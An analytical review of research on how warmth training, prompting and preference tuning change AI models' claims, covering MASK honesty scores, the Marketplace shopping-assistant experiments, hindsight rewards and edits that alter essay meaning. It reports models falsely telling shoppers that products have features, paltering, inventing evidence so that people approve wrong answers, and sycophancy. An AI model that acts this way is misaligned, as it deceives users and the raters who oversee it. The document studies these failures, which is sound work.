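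Together, the studies support a narrower conclusion than either abstract states. Some of the accuracy loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found may come from further training on ShareGPT, particularly in the smallest model. But distribution shift does not easily explain why larger models stayed accurate when trained on cold answers and became less accurate when trained on warm answers in the same conversations.

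### Changing tone with a prompt

A system prompt can make a model warmer without any training, so any accuracy it loses can't come from distribution shift in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues gave warmth instructions to three of their original models and found smaller and less consistent accuracy losses than after training. In the earlier version of the paper, Qwen 32B became 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions and 9.3 points less accurate when the user stated a false belief, but Llama 70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions.

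Shi and colleagues used a similar prompt and also found mixed effects. The prompt reduced Llama 8B's score on TruthfulQA from 74% to 58% and on MedQA from 55% to 43%, but raised its score on GSM8K from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions led the model to set out its reasoning. A second prompt, which asked for warmth where appropriate but told the model to correct misunderstandings directly, raised TruthfulQA to 80% and MedQA to 61%. With this second prompt, answers to mental-health questions were more empathetic than with the plain prompt, but much less so than with the uniformly warm one.

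Warmth can therefore change a model's claims without any training, though an instruction to be accurate can prevent the loss of accuracy. Such an instruction can also make a model less warm. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, but seven more often failed to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of the four models tested with it.

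### Training on questions closer to the tests

If distribution shift causes the losses, training data that resemble the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from ten sources, including mathematics problems, medical questions, safety problems and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one warm throughout and one with a tone adapted to the situation. The adaptive answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where the user might be wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

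Uniformly warm training can leave a model's factual accuracy mostly intact. After this training, no model's score on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA changed by more than 3 points. The dataset included training questions from MedQA, which could have offset some harm on that benchmark, but none from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether emotional messages made these models less accurate. Adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to TriviaQA questions lowered Llama's score by 4 points before warm training and by 5 points after. DeepSeek's score fell by 4 points before and 1 point after. Warm training did not make either model much more sensitive to emotion on this test, whereas sadness had a large effect on Ibrahim's Llama models.

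Other research also suggests that the side effects of warmth depend on the training data. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made four models warmer and safer, although their MMLU scores fell modestly. The study also found that, before training, the patterns of internal activity associated with warmth and with complying with harmful requests overlapped strongly in Llama 3.1 8B but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen. This may help explain why the same change of tone affects models differently.

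### Honesty under pressure

The clearest drawback of uniform warmth in Shi and colleagues' second experiment appeared on MASK, the honesty benchmark from Ren and colleagues. Each MASK item concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to answer falsely, for instance by assigning it a role in which the truth is inconvenient, while others use neutral questions to elicit its belief. A judge model then classifies each reply by the answer it supports.

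The true poverty rate was 11.4%. Suppose a model consistently says "above 5%" when asked neutrally. The table shows how MASK would classify its reply under pressure.

| Reply under pressure | Classification |
|---|---|
| "The rate was above 5%." | Honest |
| "The rate was below 5%." | Lie |
| "Poverty is hard to measure." | Evasion, which does not count as a lie |

MASK scores honesty separately from the accuracy of a model's beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Ten prominent models in 2025 lied on 27% to 63% of items, depending on the model.

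Shi and colleagues reported the percentage of honest answers to a single pressure prompt. The table gives their results for both training datasets.

| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| ShareGPT, original answers | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| ShareGPT, warm | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Test-like data, warm | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Test-like data, adaptive | 42 | 51 | 62 |

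On the test-like data, every model scored lowest on honesty after uniformly warm training. But Shi and colleagues did not train a neutral version on this dataset, so the result doesn't establish that warmth caused the low scores. The ShareGPT experiment included a neutral version, and the warm models scored higher than the neutral ones in all three families.

Adaptive models scored higher than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons, which is the most consistent pattern in the table. Tone may not be the only reason. In the test-like dataset, GPT-4o wrote separate answers for the two versions instead of rewording a shared answer, and the adaptive version included firm replies to users who might be wrong. Those replies could have taught the models to reject false claims as well as to sound firm. Some gaps are also small. DeepSeek's scores of 55% and 62% differ by about nine of the 125 test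 items.

"Honesty" here also has a narrower meaning than it appears to. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, including pressure to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or write disinformation. Shi and colleagues used 125 items, the same number as in the disinformation set, and the example they print asks for a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landings were a hoax. Ibrahim and colleagues also used MASK's disinformation items, but their published examples are plain questions about whether such claims are true.

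A user who asks for a hoax article generally knows it will be false. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) therefore treats these requests as a matter of harmlessness, not of honesty towards the user. It found that training against deception halved lying about facts under pressure but reduced the writing of requested falsehoods by only a quarter. Shi's warm models probably scored low because they were more willing to write false material on request. That is a change in content, but it does not show that the models would lie to a user who sincerely asked about the Moon landings.

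### What follows for preference tuning

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning in their main experiments. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) notes that this method, unlike DPO, does not contrast wanted answers with unwanted ones. Because of this difference, the side effects of warmth could be larger or smaller in preference tuning.

The effects could be larger when a model is rewarded only for warmth. Ibrahim's rewritten answers were supposed to keep the original content, and imitating warm but accurate answers should help a model stay accurate to some degree. A reward for warmth alone provides no such examples, so agreement with false claims could rise, as in the earlier calculation where raters rewarded only warmth.

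They could be smaller because reinforcement learning usually trains on the model's own answers, so the model does not have to imitate unfamiliar text. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits the change.

Shi and colleagues' small reinforcement-learning experiment is the closest test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 emotional messages, using another model's judgement of empathy as the main reward. Smaller reward terms encouraged clear, objective and accurate answers and discouraged excessive length. However, nothing checked the answers against known facts.

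| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling answers (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |

The lower scores on TriviaQA and MASK are what we would expect if warmth and content were linked, but the evidence is weak. Shi and colleagues trained one model once and had no comparison model with a neutral reward. The drop on MASK is about eight answers out of 125. TriviaQA required an exact match, so the model could lose marks for phrasing a correct answer more conversationally.

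A DPO experiment on tone alone would need pairs of answers that make the same claims with the same commitment and differ only in manner. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) attempted something similar in *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, an unpublished course report from Stanford University. They gave Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, supervised training, then applied DPO to versions of UltraFeedback in which another model had written new preferred answers in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic style.

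The rejected answers stayed the same, so each pair compared a new answer by one model with an old answer by another, and the two could differ in quality and content as well as tone. The results are still suggestive. The sycophantic version praised users at length and answered one user's question, which contained no claim, with "You're absolutely right".

The project's headline figures make the loss of accuracy look larger than it was. The authoritative version's accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.30, but this score is the average share of the other tested models that a model beat. When several models perform almost equally, a small change can move one of them down several places. The authoritative version's MMLU score fell only from 47.8% to 46.0%. The restyled versions were also trained with a much weaker penalty for departing from the reference model than the ordinary DPO version was, so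 differences between the restyled versions and the ordinary one may not come from style.

A controlled study of DPO on tone alone therefore appears to be missing, but developers may be running a version of it by accident, because most of the preference pairs they use to teach facts may teach style instead. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examined pairs designed to teach a model new facts. In about two thirds of the pairs in one dataset, and 85% in another, the rejected answer was also factually correct, so the two answers differed only in style.

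## Experiments that compare what a model claims with what it believes

Experiments on tone can show that a warmer model makes more false claims, but they rarely show whether the model had the right answer available, so it is hard to tell dishonesty from a mistake. One research group made this easier by putting the facts in the prompt. It found that preference tuning greatly weakened the link between those facts and the models' claims, though the training it used favoured false claims more than usual.

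### A shop assistant that can see the specifications

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models in a simulated online shop called Marketplace. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a shopper chooses between three products and insists on one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The shopper can always see the prices but has to ask the assistant about everything else. The assistant has a list of eight attributes for each product.

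For the main test, the researchers varied what the list said about the wanted feature of the cheapest product. The feature was present, unspecified or absent, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They chose the cheapest product because shoppers would be happiest to hear that it met their needs. A language model acting as judge then recorded whether the assistant had said that the feature was present, said that it was absent or left the matter uncertain. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent, before and after preference tuning:

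| Feature according to the list | Assistant said "present" | Assistant was uncertain | Assistant said "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Its false claims that a feature was present rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the list left the feature unspecified, and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the list marked it as absent.

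The middle and bottom rows of the table show different changes in content. When the feature was unspecified, Llama 3 mostly stopped saying that it did not know, which is a change in commitment. When the feature was absent, it often replaced a correct "no" with a false "yes", which reverses a claim. Across the three conditions, the share of replies that matched the list fell from 71% to 44%.

Liang and colleagues report that the association between the list and the model's claims, measured by Cramér's V (0 is none, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. They also conclude that training increased false claims more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. That is true in percentage points (64 against 56) but not in relative terms, since the rate rose about fourfold when the feature was unspecified and nearly sixfold when it was absent.

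### How the training rewarded a false "yes"

The tuned models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call the method RLHF, but the feedback came from another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which simulated the shopper. It read conversations with the assistants of two shops and chose the service it rated more satisfactory. Each model learned from 10,000 such comparisons. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority's choice matched the simulated shopper's in all ten.

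The simulated shopper chose without learning whether the product had the feature. If one assistant truthfully says that no television in the shop has 8K resolution and another falsely says that two do, the second seems more useful, and nothing in either conversation reveals the falsehood. Ordinary preference data favor such false answers less, because raters can check many of the answers, as the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could.

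It is less clear what training the models had received beforehand. Liang and colleagues call them base models, but the names they give, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, could refer to either Meta's base releases or its assistants. The printed replies from before the shop training open with phrases such as "I'd be happy to help you with that" and compare the options in an orderly way, so the models had probably already learned to act as assistants. According to Meta's *llama2 7b chat* model card, the assistant versions of Llama 2 were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

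If the researchers started from those versions, the experiment measures how a narrow second round of preference tuning changes a model that has already had a broad one. It would provide little evidence about what changes when a base model is turned into an assistant. The comparison is still informative because it tests the same model before and after training for shoppers' immediate satisfaction.

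### Estimating what a model believes

MASK estimates what a model believes from consistent answers to neutral questions, and Liu and Cohan used repeated answers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues asked the model whether a product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no. They took the probability that the reply's first token was "1" as the strength of the model's belief.

This method needs only one question and gives a graded result, but the result depends on which answers the question allows. The question about belief allowed only "yes" or "no", while the question about the assistant's claim also allowed "uncertain". If the list does not mention the resolution, both "yes" and "no" are wrong, and even a model that has read the list correctly must divide its probability between them. A belief of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model read the list correctly or that it misread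 it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

Training can also affect the belief test, since the same network answers both questions. A model that has learned to tell shoppers "yes" might also become more likely to choose "1". Researchers would then mistake a habit for a false belief and underestimate the model's dishonesty.

Liang and colleagues found that after training, the models claimed that features were present much more often, especially when their measured belief was low. They conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The table only partly supports this, because the list still influenced Llama 3's answers. After training, Llama 3 claimed that a feature was present in 98% of cases where it was present and 68% of cases where it was absent.

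Results in *RLHS* suggest that the models may also have become somewhat confused about what is true. Training for immediate satisfaction lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, which Liang and colleagues scored by checking whether a model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one. This method resembles their later test of belief. On another benchmark, Llama 3's accuracy at recognising invented answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%, although the training data concerned only shopping.

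Comparing the assistant's claims with the product list avoids most of these problems. The comparison shows that the assistant contradicted or went beyond the information in its prompt, although it does not show what the model believed. It is therefore the study's strongest evidence that preference tuning can change what a model claims.

### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care either way. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the Bullshit Index (BI), by measuring how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs:

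BI = 1 − |r|

r = (average belief behind "yes" claims − average belief behind "no" claims) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "yes". An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. The next table gives an invented example with four products and four assistants that hold the same beliefs.

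| Product | Belief that it has the feature | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 | Assistant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.14 | −0.99 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

Assistant 2's average belief is 0.633 for its "yes" claims and 0.1 for its "no" claim. The standard deviation is 0.354 and q is 0.75, so r = 0.533 / 0.354 × 0.433, or about 0.65. Assistant 4 always says the opposite of what it believes. Because systematic lying also depends on the truth, its index is as low as that of the honest Assistant 1, and only the sign of the correlation distinguishes the two.

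In Marketplace, the measured index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it. The change is too large to be chance, but it does not necessarily mean that the model became indifferent to the truth. Assistant 2 still tracks the truth as it sees it, since it says "no" only about the product it considers least likely to have the feature. It has lowered its standard for saying "yes", and that alone raises the index from 0.01 to 0.35. If an assistant says "yes" about every product, the index cannot be calculated, because the formula requires at least one "no".

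The index also doesn't measure how firmly a model states its claims. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer without hedging, so users who trust it fully will be wrong 30% of the time. Because its claims match its beliefs, the index would not show that it states them too firmly.

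The very high scores that Liang and colleagues report for two commercial models, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, also warrant caution. That test used only scenarios in which the prompt stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk, and checked whether the model disclosed it. A model that understood its prompts would strongly believe every stated drawback. When beliefs barely vary, their correlation with anything else tends to be weak, even if the model usually discloses the drawbacks. The printed figures are also inconsistent, because the correlation beside the score of 0.952 is −0.48, which would give a score of 0.52.

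### Four kinds of misleading language

Liang and colleagues also used the language model o3-mini to check replies for four kinds of misleading language. Paltering means using true statements to give a false impression, usually by leaving something out. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". They compared replies from before and after the shop training on Marketplace, BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios with other assistant roles) and political prompts. The table shows the increases, apparently in percentage points, and the part of an answer that each kind mainly affects.

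| Kind of language | Mainly affects | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Register | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | Commitment | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | Claims, through omission | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Claims and commitment | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The categories overlap in practice. In one scenario, a shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one and gave the cheaper one's price, $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model whose filter type the list did not specify. It said this model "may meet your requirement", praised its price and bagless design, and did not mention the missing information. Liang and colleagues class the reply as paltering, but "may" is also a hedge and the praise is partly a matter of register.

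Another example shows why counting hedges can mislead. A shopper asked which of the three listed televisions had HDR, a display feature that the list left unspecified. Before training, the assistant said it had no information about HDR, though it still leaned towards one television. After training, it said two of them were "likely" to have HDR. "Likely" counts as a hedge, but here it expresses more confidence than the earlier reply did.

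In the shop setting used for training, the kinds of language that change claims increased most. On political prompts, weasel words and empty rhetoric increased more. False claims may have stayed largely within the trained task while vaguer and more inflated wording spread further, but the labels are too uncertain to establish that.

Liang and colleagues had ten people judge each kind of language in each of 30 BullshitEval replies, with 1,200 participants in all. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The automated judge matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least eight of the ten people agreed. But matching the majority is weak evidence that the judge is accurate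 when people agree with each other little more than they would by chance.

In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first, and 89% to 96% of their responses agreed with it. Liang and colleagues note that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants. The low agreement in the first study affects this table much more than the main results, because it is easier to tell whether a reply says that a television has 8K resolution than whether it is evasive.

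The researchers also estimated how the shopper's outcome, scored from −1 to 1, varied with each kind of language when the other three were held constant. Outcomes were 0.49 points worse with paltering before training and 0.89 points worse after it. With unverified claims, they were 0.58 points worse before training and 0.53 points worse after. Empty rhetoric had no reliable association with outcomes at either point, and weasel words were associated with slightly worse outcomes only before training. In this task, outcomes were therefore worst with misleading claims and omissions, and differed little with inflated style. The analysis doesn't establish cause, because an assistant may palter most often when the shop has nothing suitable to sell.

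### Wrong answers that people approve

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, and checked their verdicts against the known correct answers. The training did not make the model better at the task, but people approved its wrong answers more often.

The participants' feedback helped explain why. On question-answering tasks, the tuned model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle causal errors. These are changes in claims as well as style, since invented evidence adds new falsehoods to the wrong answer.

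Wen and colleagues measured whether people could spot errors, not whether the model believed its own answers. A model could become more persuasive about a mistake it had made sincerely. Marketplace does compare the model's claims with what it believes, because the prompt contains the correct information, but its raters are simulated and its task is much narrower. Both experiments suggest that preference tuning is most likely to encourage false claims when the judge cannot tell them from true ones.

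The Marketplace evidence comes from two papers by one group that use the same trained models, so the second does not independently replicate the first. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues found the same split between satisfaction and real benefit with both Llama models, with PPO and DPO, and in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, so a quirk of one algorithm or product list is an unlikely explanation. But both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and each learned from a single kind of task. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds at once, including some where a program checks the answer.

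### Rewards based on later outcomes

If false claims earn high ratings because the shopper rates the conversation too early, one remedy is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation") does this. After each conversation, the simulated shopper decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. For example, the shopper discovers that the new television has only 4K resolution. The assistant can still influence the purchase, but the shopper knows how it turned out before rating the service.

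To measure the real benefit to shoppers, Liang and colleagues gave a purchase without the required feature a score of −1 and no purchase a score of 0. When a purchase had the feature and price mattered, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 and the shopper pays $1,860 for another suitable one, the score is 0.77. The table shows average benefit and satisfaction for Llama 2 7B, both on a scale from −1 to 1. "Hindsight" means that shoppers learned only about the product they bought.

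| Training method | When the shopper judged the service | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. Hindsight made the average benefit positive, although satisfaction was much lower. PPO with hindsight still achieved a benefit of 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate.

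The researchers also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Participants were more satisfied with the hindsight-trained version once they knew the outcome, and they regretted fewer purchases. Satisfaction with the other version dropped sharply when people learned what they had bought.

This kind of reward corrects only the claims that the outcome exposes. In one failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two on the list had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model qualified. The shopper bought it, found that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues tested a version that told shoppers about all the products, which would reveal the mistake, but real customers seldom learn that much about what they didn't buy. Outcomes are even harder to observe when an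 assistant explains a historical event or comments on a poem.

DeVilling proposes changing the judgements instead. Developers would train raters to penalise unsupported assertions and to reward an assistant for admitting that it does not know. This could help where no later outcome is available, but it would have to overcome raters' dislike of expressed uncertainty. Raters would also need to recognise unsupported claims, which Marketplace's simulated shoppers could not do.

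### Whether a model can be indifferent to the truth

Philosophers disagree about whether "indifference to truth" describes a language model or only the people who build and use it. In an abstract reproduced on Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* page, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose.

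Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu also apply the word "bullshit" to language models, but they base it on the designers' intentions and deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that a system can have an "effective" belief, meaning how it represents the world internally, and an "effective" intent, meaning the outcomes it prioritises. They therefore treat models as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

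DeVilling takes a position between these two, arguing that a model has no beliefs or intentions but that training can still make it produce assertions that succeed because of the impression they make, not because of evidence. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", or "bullshit without bullshitter". For example, a model may give the exact time in Tokyo and then, when the user challenges it, reply that it cannot know the time. DeVilling attributes the first answer to a reward for seeming helpful and sees no need to assume that the model meant to deceive anyone.

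*Output first* (2026), the abstract of a talk, agrees with David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who argue that an account of bullshit in language models should look at what the models produce and not at the process behind it. A critic writing on Springer Nature Communities objects to the word "bullshit" because it borrows "moral heat" from human cases. The critic would rather ask whether a system is reliable to interact with, for instance whether it points to sources and accepts corrections, and sees reliability as a problem of design and incentives.

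The Marketplace results do not settle whether models have beliefs, and they do not need to, since the measurements only compare two kinds of output. Calling the result indifference is a stronger claim than that comparison supports. Tuning made Llama 3 much less sensitive to the truth, but it still claimed a feature 30 percentage points less often when the product lacked it. A completely indifferent assistant would claim the feature equally often in both cases.

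The accounts also differ on where the problem begins. Hicks and colleagues apply their criticism to language models in general, which would make base models indifferent to truth even before preference tuning. DeVilling blames RLHF, arguing that its reward gives a model no incentive to be truthful. That is a fair description of the Marketplace training, where the simulated shoppers could not detect a false claim, but it is too strong for preference tuning as a whole, since Wang and colleagues' reward models usually chose the correct answer when style did not interfere.

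## What changes when a model is asked to edit only the surface of a text

Changes in content are easy to see when a model edits a text, because a human author has already decided what the text claims. If someone asks a model to correct the grammar and it also changes a claim, a reader can find the change by comparing the two versions, whether or not the claim is true.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of programs that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted, strictly defines a surface edit, or "presentation-only" edit. Such an edit keeps the same claims with the same strength and scope, changes no hedges or intensifiers, and leaves every number, citation and attribution in place. By this definition, replacing "may" with "will" changes the content.

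### Writers who hand over the essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) first studied a less restricted kind of help than surface editing. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used the model for less than 40% of their text or not at all, and the researchers classed the other 27 as heavy users. They then used GPT-4o to classify each essay as for, against or neutral.

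The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among the 45 people who had no model. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 34%, or from 40% to about 68%. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

A neutral essay makes a different claim from one that answers yes or no, so this result is direct evidence of a difference in content. It is weaker evidence that the model caused the difference, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Those without a firm opinion may have been more likely both to let the model do the writing and to end up neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access to a model with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the reported test covers only the heavy users.

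One printed conversation shows how hard it is to tell whose position an essay expresses. The writer asked the model for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but money alone cannot bring happiness. The writer chose this balanced thesis, but the model had just suggested something similar in a list of ideas.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, pairing a human-written review of each paper with one apparently written by a model. The model reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, and commented less often on clarity. The abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. Here too, reviewers chose whether to use a model.

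### Eighty-six essays and five instructions

For a closer test of editing, the researchers used essays people wrote before ChatGPT existed. *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) describes how 86 people, mostly university students, wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received an expert's feedback and revised their drafts.

Annotators labelled each revision as surface (word usage, spelling and grammar, or organisation) or content (such as claims, reasoning, evidence and precision). Changing "China" to "mainland China" counts as content because it narrows the claim. But in one of Kashefi and colleagues' examples, changing "rather antisocial" to "somewhat antisocial" is labelled as word usage. Many readers would find "somewhat" milder, so even a revision carefully labelled as surface can slightly change what a text says.

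Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They used five instructions (general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion), each with and without the expert's feedback. The paper describes minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the printed prompt reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". For the grammar edits, they told the models to revise the essay for grammar but did not tell them to leave the content alone.

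Under the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. GPT-5 mini also used 27% more nouns. This resembles the noun-heavy style that corpus studies found in tuned models. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, well short of the "roughly doubling" that the paper's introduction describes. When writers revised their own texts, each of these measures typically changed by less than 5%.

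These counts mostly describe register, though they can also reflect changes in content. A pronoun may disappear because the model made a sentence more formal or because it removed the writer's anecdote. Counts of emotional words are just as ambiguous, since a word list scores "the cars are safe" and "the cars are not safe" the same.

### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

The clearest change in content occurred when the Claude model edited a student's text for grammar. The student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars.

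| Student's draft | Model's grammar edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The reason is reversed |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | The hedge is gone |
| No condition | "until we can implement them efficiently" | A new claim about when America will be ready |
| "lingering tension" | Tension that lasts "until production costs are reduced" | A new claim about how long the tension will last |

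The student's reason means that the benefits are at most as large as the drawbacks, but the model changed it to mean that they are at least as large. The model kept the conclusion that America is not ready for self-driving cars, even though the new reason doesn't support it. The reversal therefore looks more like a mistake made while swapping synonyms than an attempt to argue for the cars. None of the four changes corrects a grammatical error.

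Most of the changes in the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues print in full are subtler. One student argued that self-driving cars would do more harm than good, and kept that conclusion word for word when revising. GPT-5 mini's versions differ:

| Version | Conclusion about self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's first and second drafts | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Grammar edit | "likely" to be a hindrance, "in the near term" |
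| Minimal edit | They "present serious trade-offs" |
| General edit | Their risks "outweigh the advantages" |

The grammar edit keeps the student's side of the argument but makes the claim less certain and limits it to the near future. It also adds a recommendation to keep testing the technology, which the student had not made. The minimal edit is the closest to neutral, but it still includes advice against rushing to replace existing cars.

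In its general edit of another essay, GPT-5 mini changed the account of a car accident. The student had called the road "windy and slippery". The model made it icy and blamed the crash partly on the driver's impaired judgement and a lapse of attention, neither of which was in the student's description of the accident.

A change in content can also improve a text. The same student had written that self-driving cars would help the environment because they would be electric. In its grammar edit, the model changed this to say that they could reduce petrol use if they are electric. This is more accurate, but it is no longer what the student claimed.

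### Why embeddings are weak evidence of meaning

A few examples cannot show how often editing changes a claim, so Abdulhai and colleagues took a broader measure using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar they are. The models' general revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the writers' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. The researchers interpret this as a large shift in meaning.

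But embeddings also respond to style, sometimes more strongly than to facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested this with 8,327 short texts and two altered versions of each. One kept the facts but changed the style, and the other kept almost all the wording but changed a fact, for instance by replacing "magnesium" with "beryllium". An off-the-shelf embedding model rated the version with the wrong fact as closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. That version's average similarity to the original was 0.99, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.83 for the accurate rewrite.

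Adeola used a different embedding model from those in the essay study, and the accurate rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Length explains part of the result, but even among the quarter of rewrites that grew least, the version with the wrong fact was closer to the original on average. Special training raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

The models' shared direction in the essay study could therefore come largely from the formal register they all adopt. Embeddings may also miss the most serious errors. For example, swapping the benefits and drawbacks in the student's sentence reverses the reason but leaves the vocabulary almost the same.

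The authors' own revisions are also an imperfect comparison because the authors were responding to feedback on their arguments. Annotators labelled 997 of their sentence-level revisions as content and only 630 as surface, so the second drafts do not show what a grammar-only edit looks like. Edits by a professional copy editor given the same instruction would be a fairer baseline.

Feedback affected the models too. On one embedding measure, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without feedback, but with feedback they moved them by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. A model asked to fix the grammar and given a list of weaknesses in the argument may reasonably address both. The examples are therefore the best support for Abdulhai and colleagues' claim that even grammar edits significantly change meaning, though they show only that such changes happen, not how common they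 are.

### How certain a paraphrase sounds

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured changes in certainty, one kind of content change. Five tuned models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each paraphrase with its source, without being told which was which, and judged whether one expressed the main finding with more certainty.

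GPT-5.4 nano changed the level of certainty in 37.5% of its paraphrases and Llama 3.3 70B in 64%, with the other models in between. Across two tasks, paraphrasing and rewriting findings as news, three of the five models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. The other two strengthened and weakened claims about equally often.

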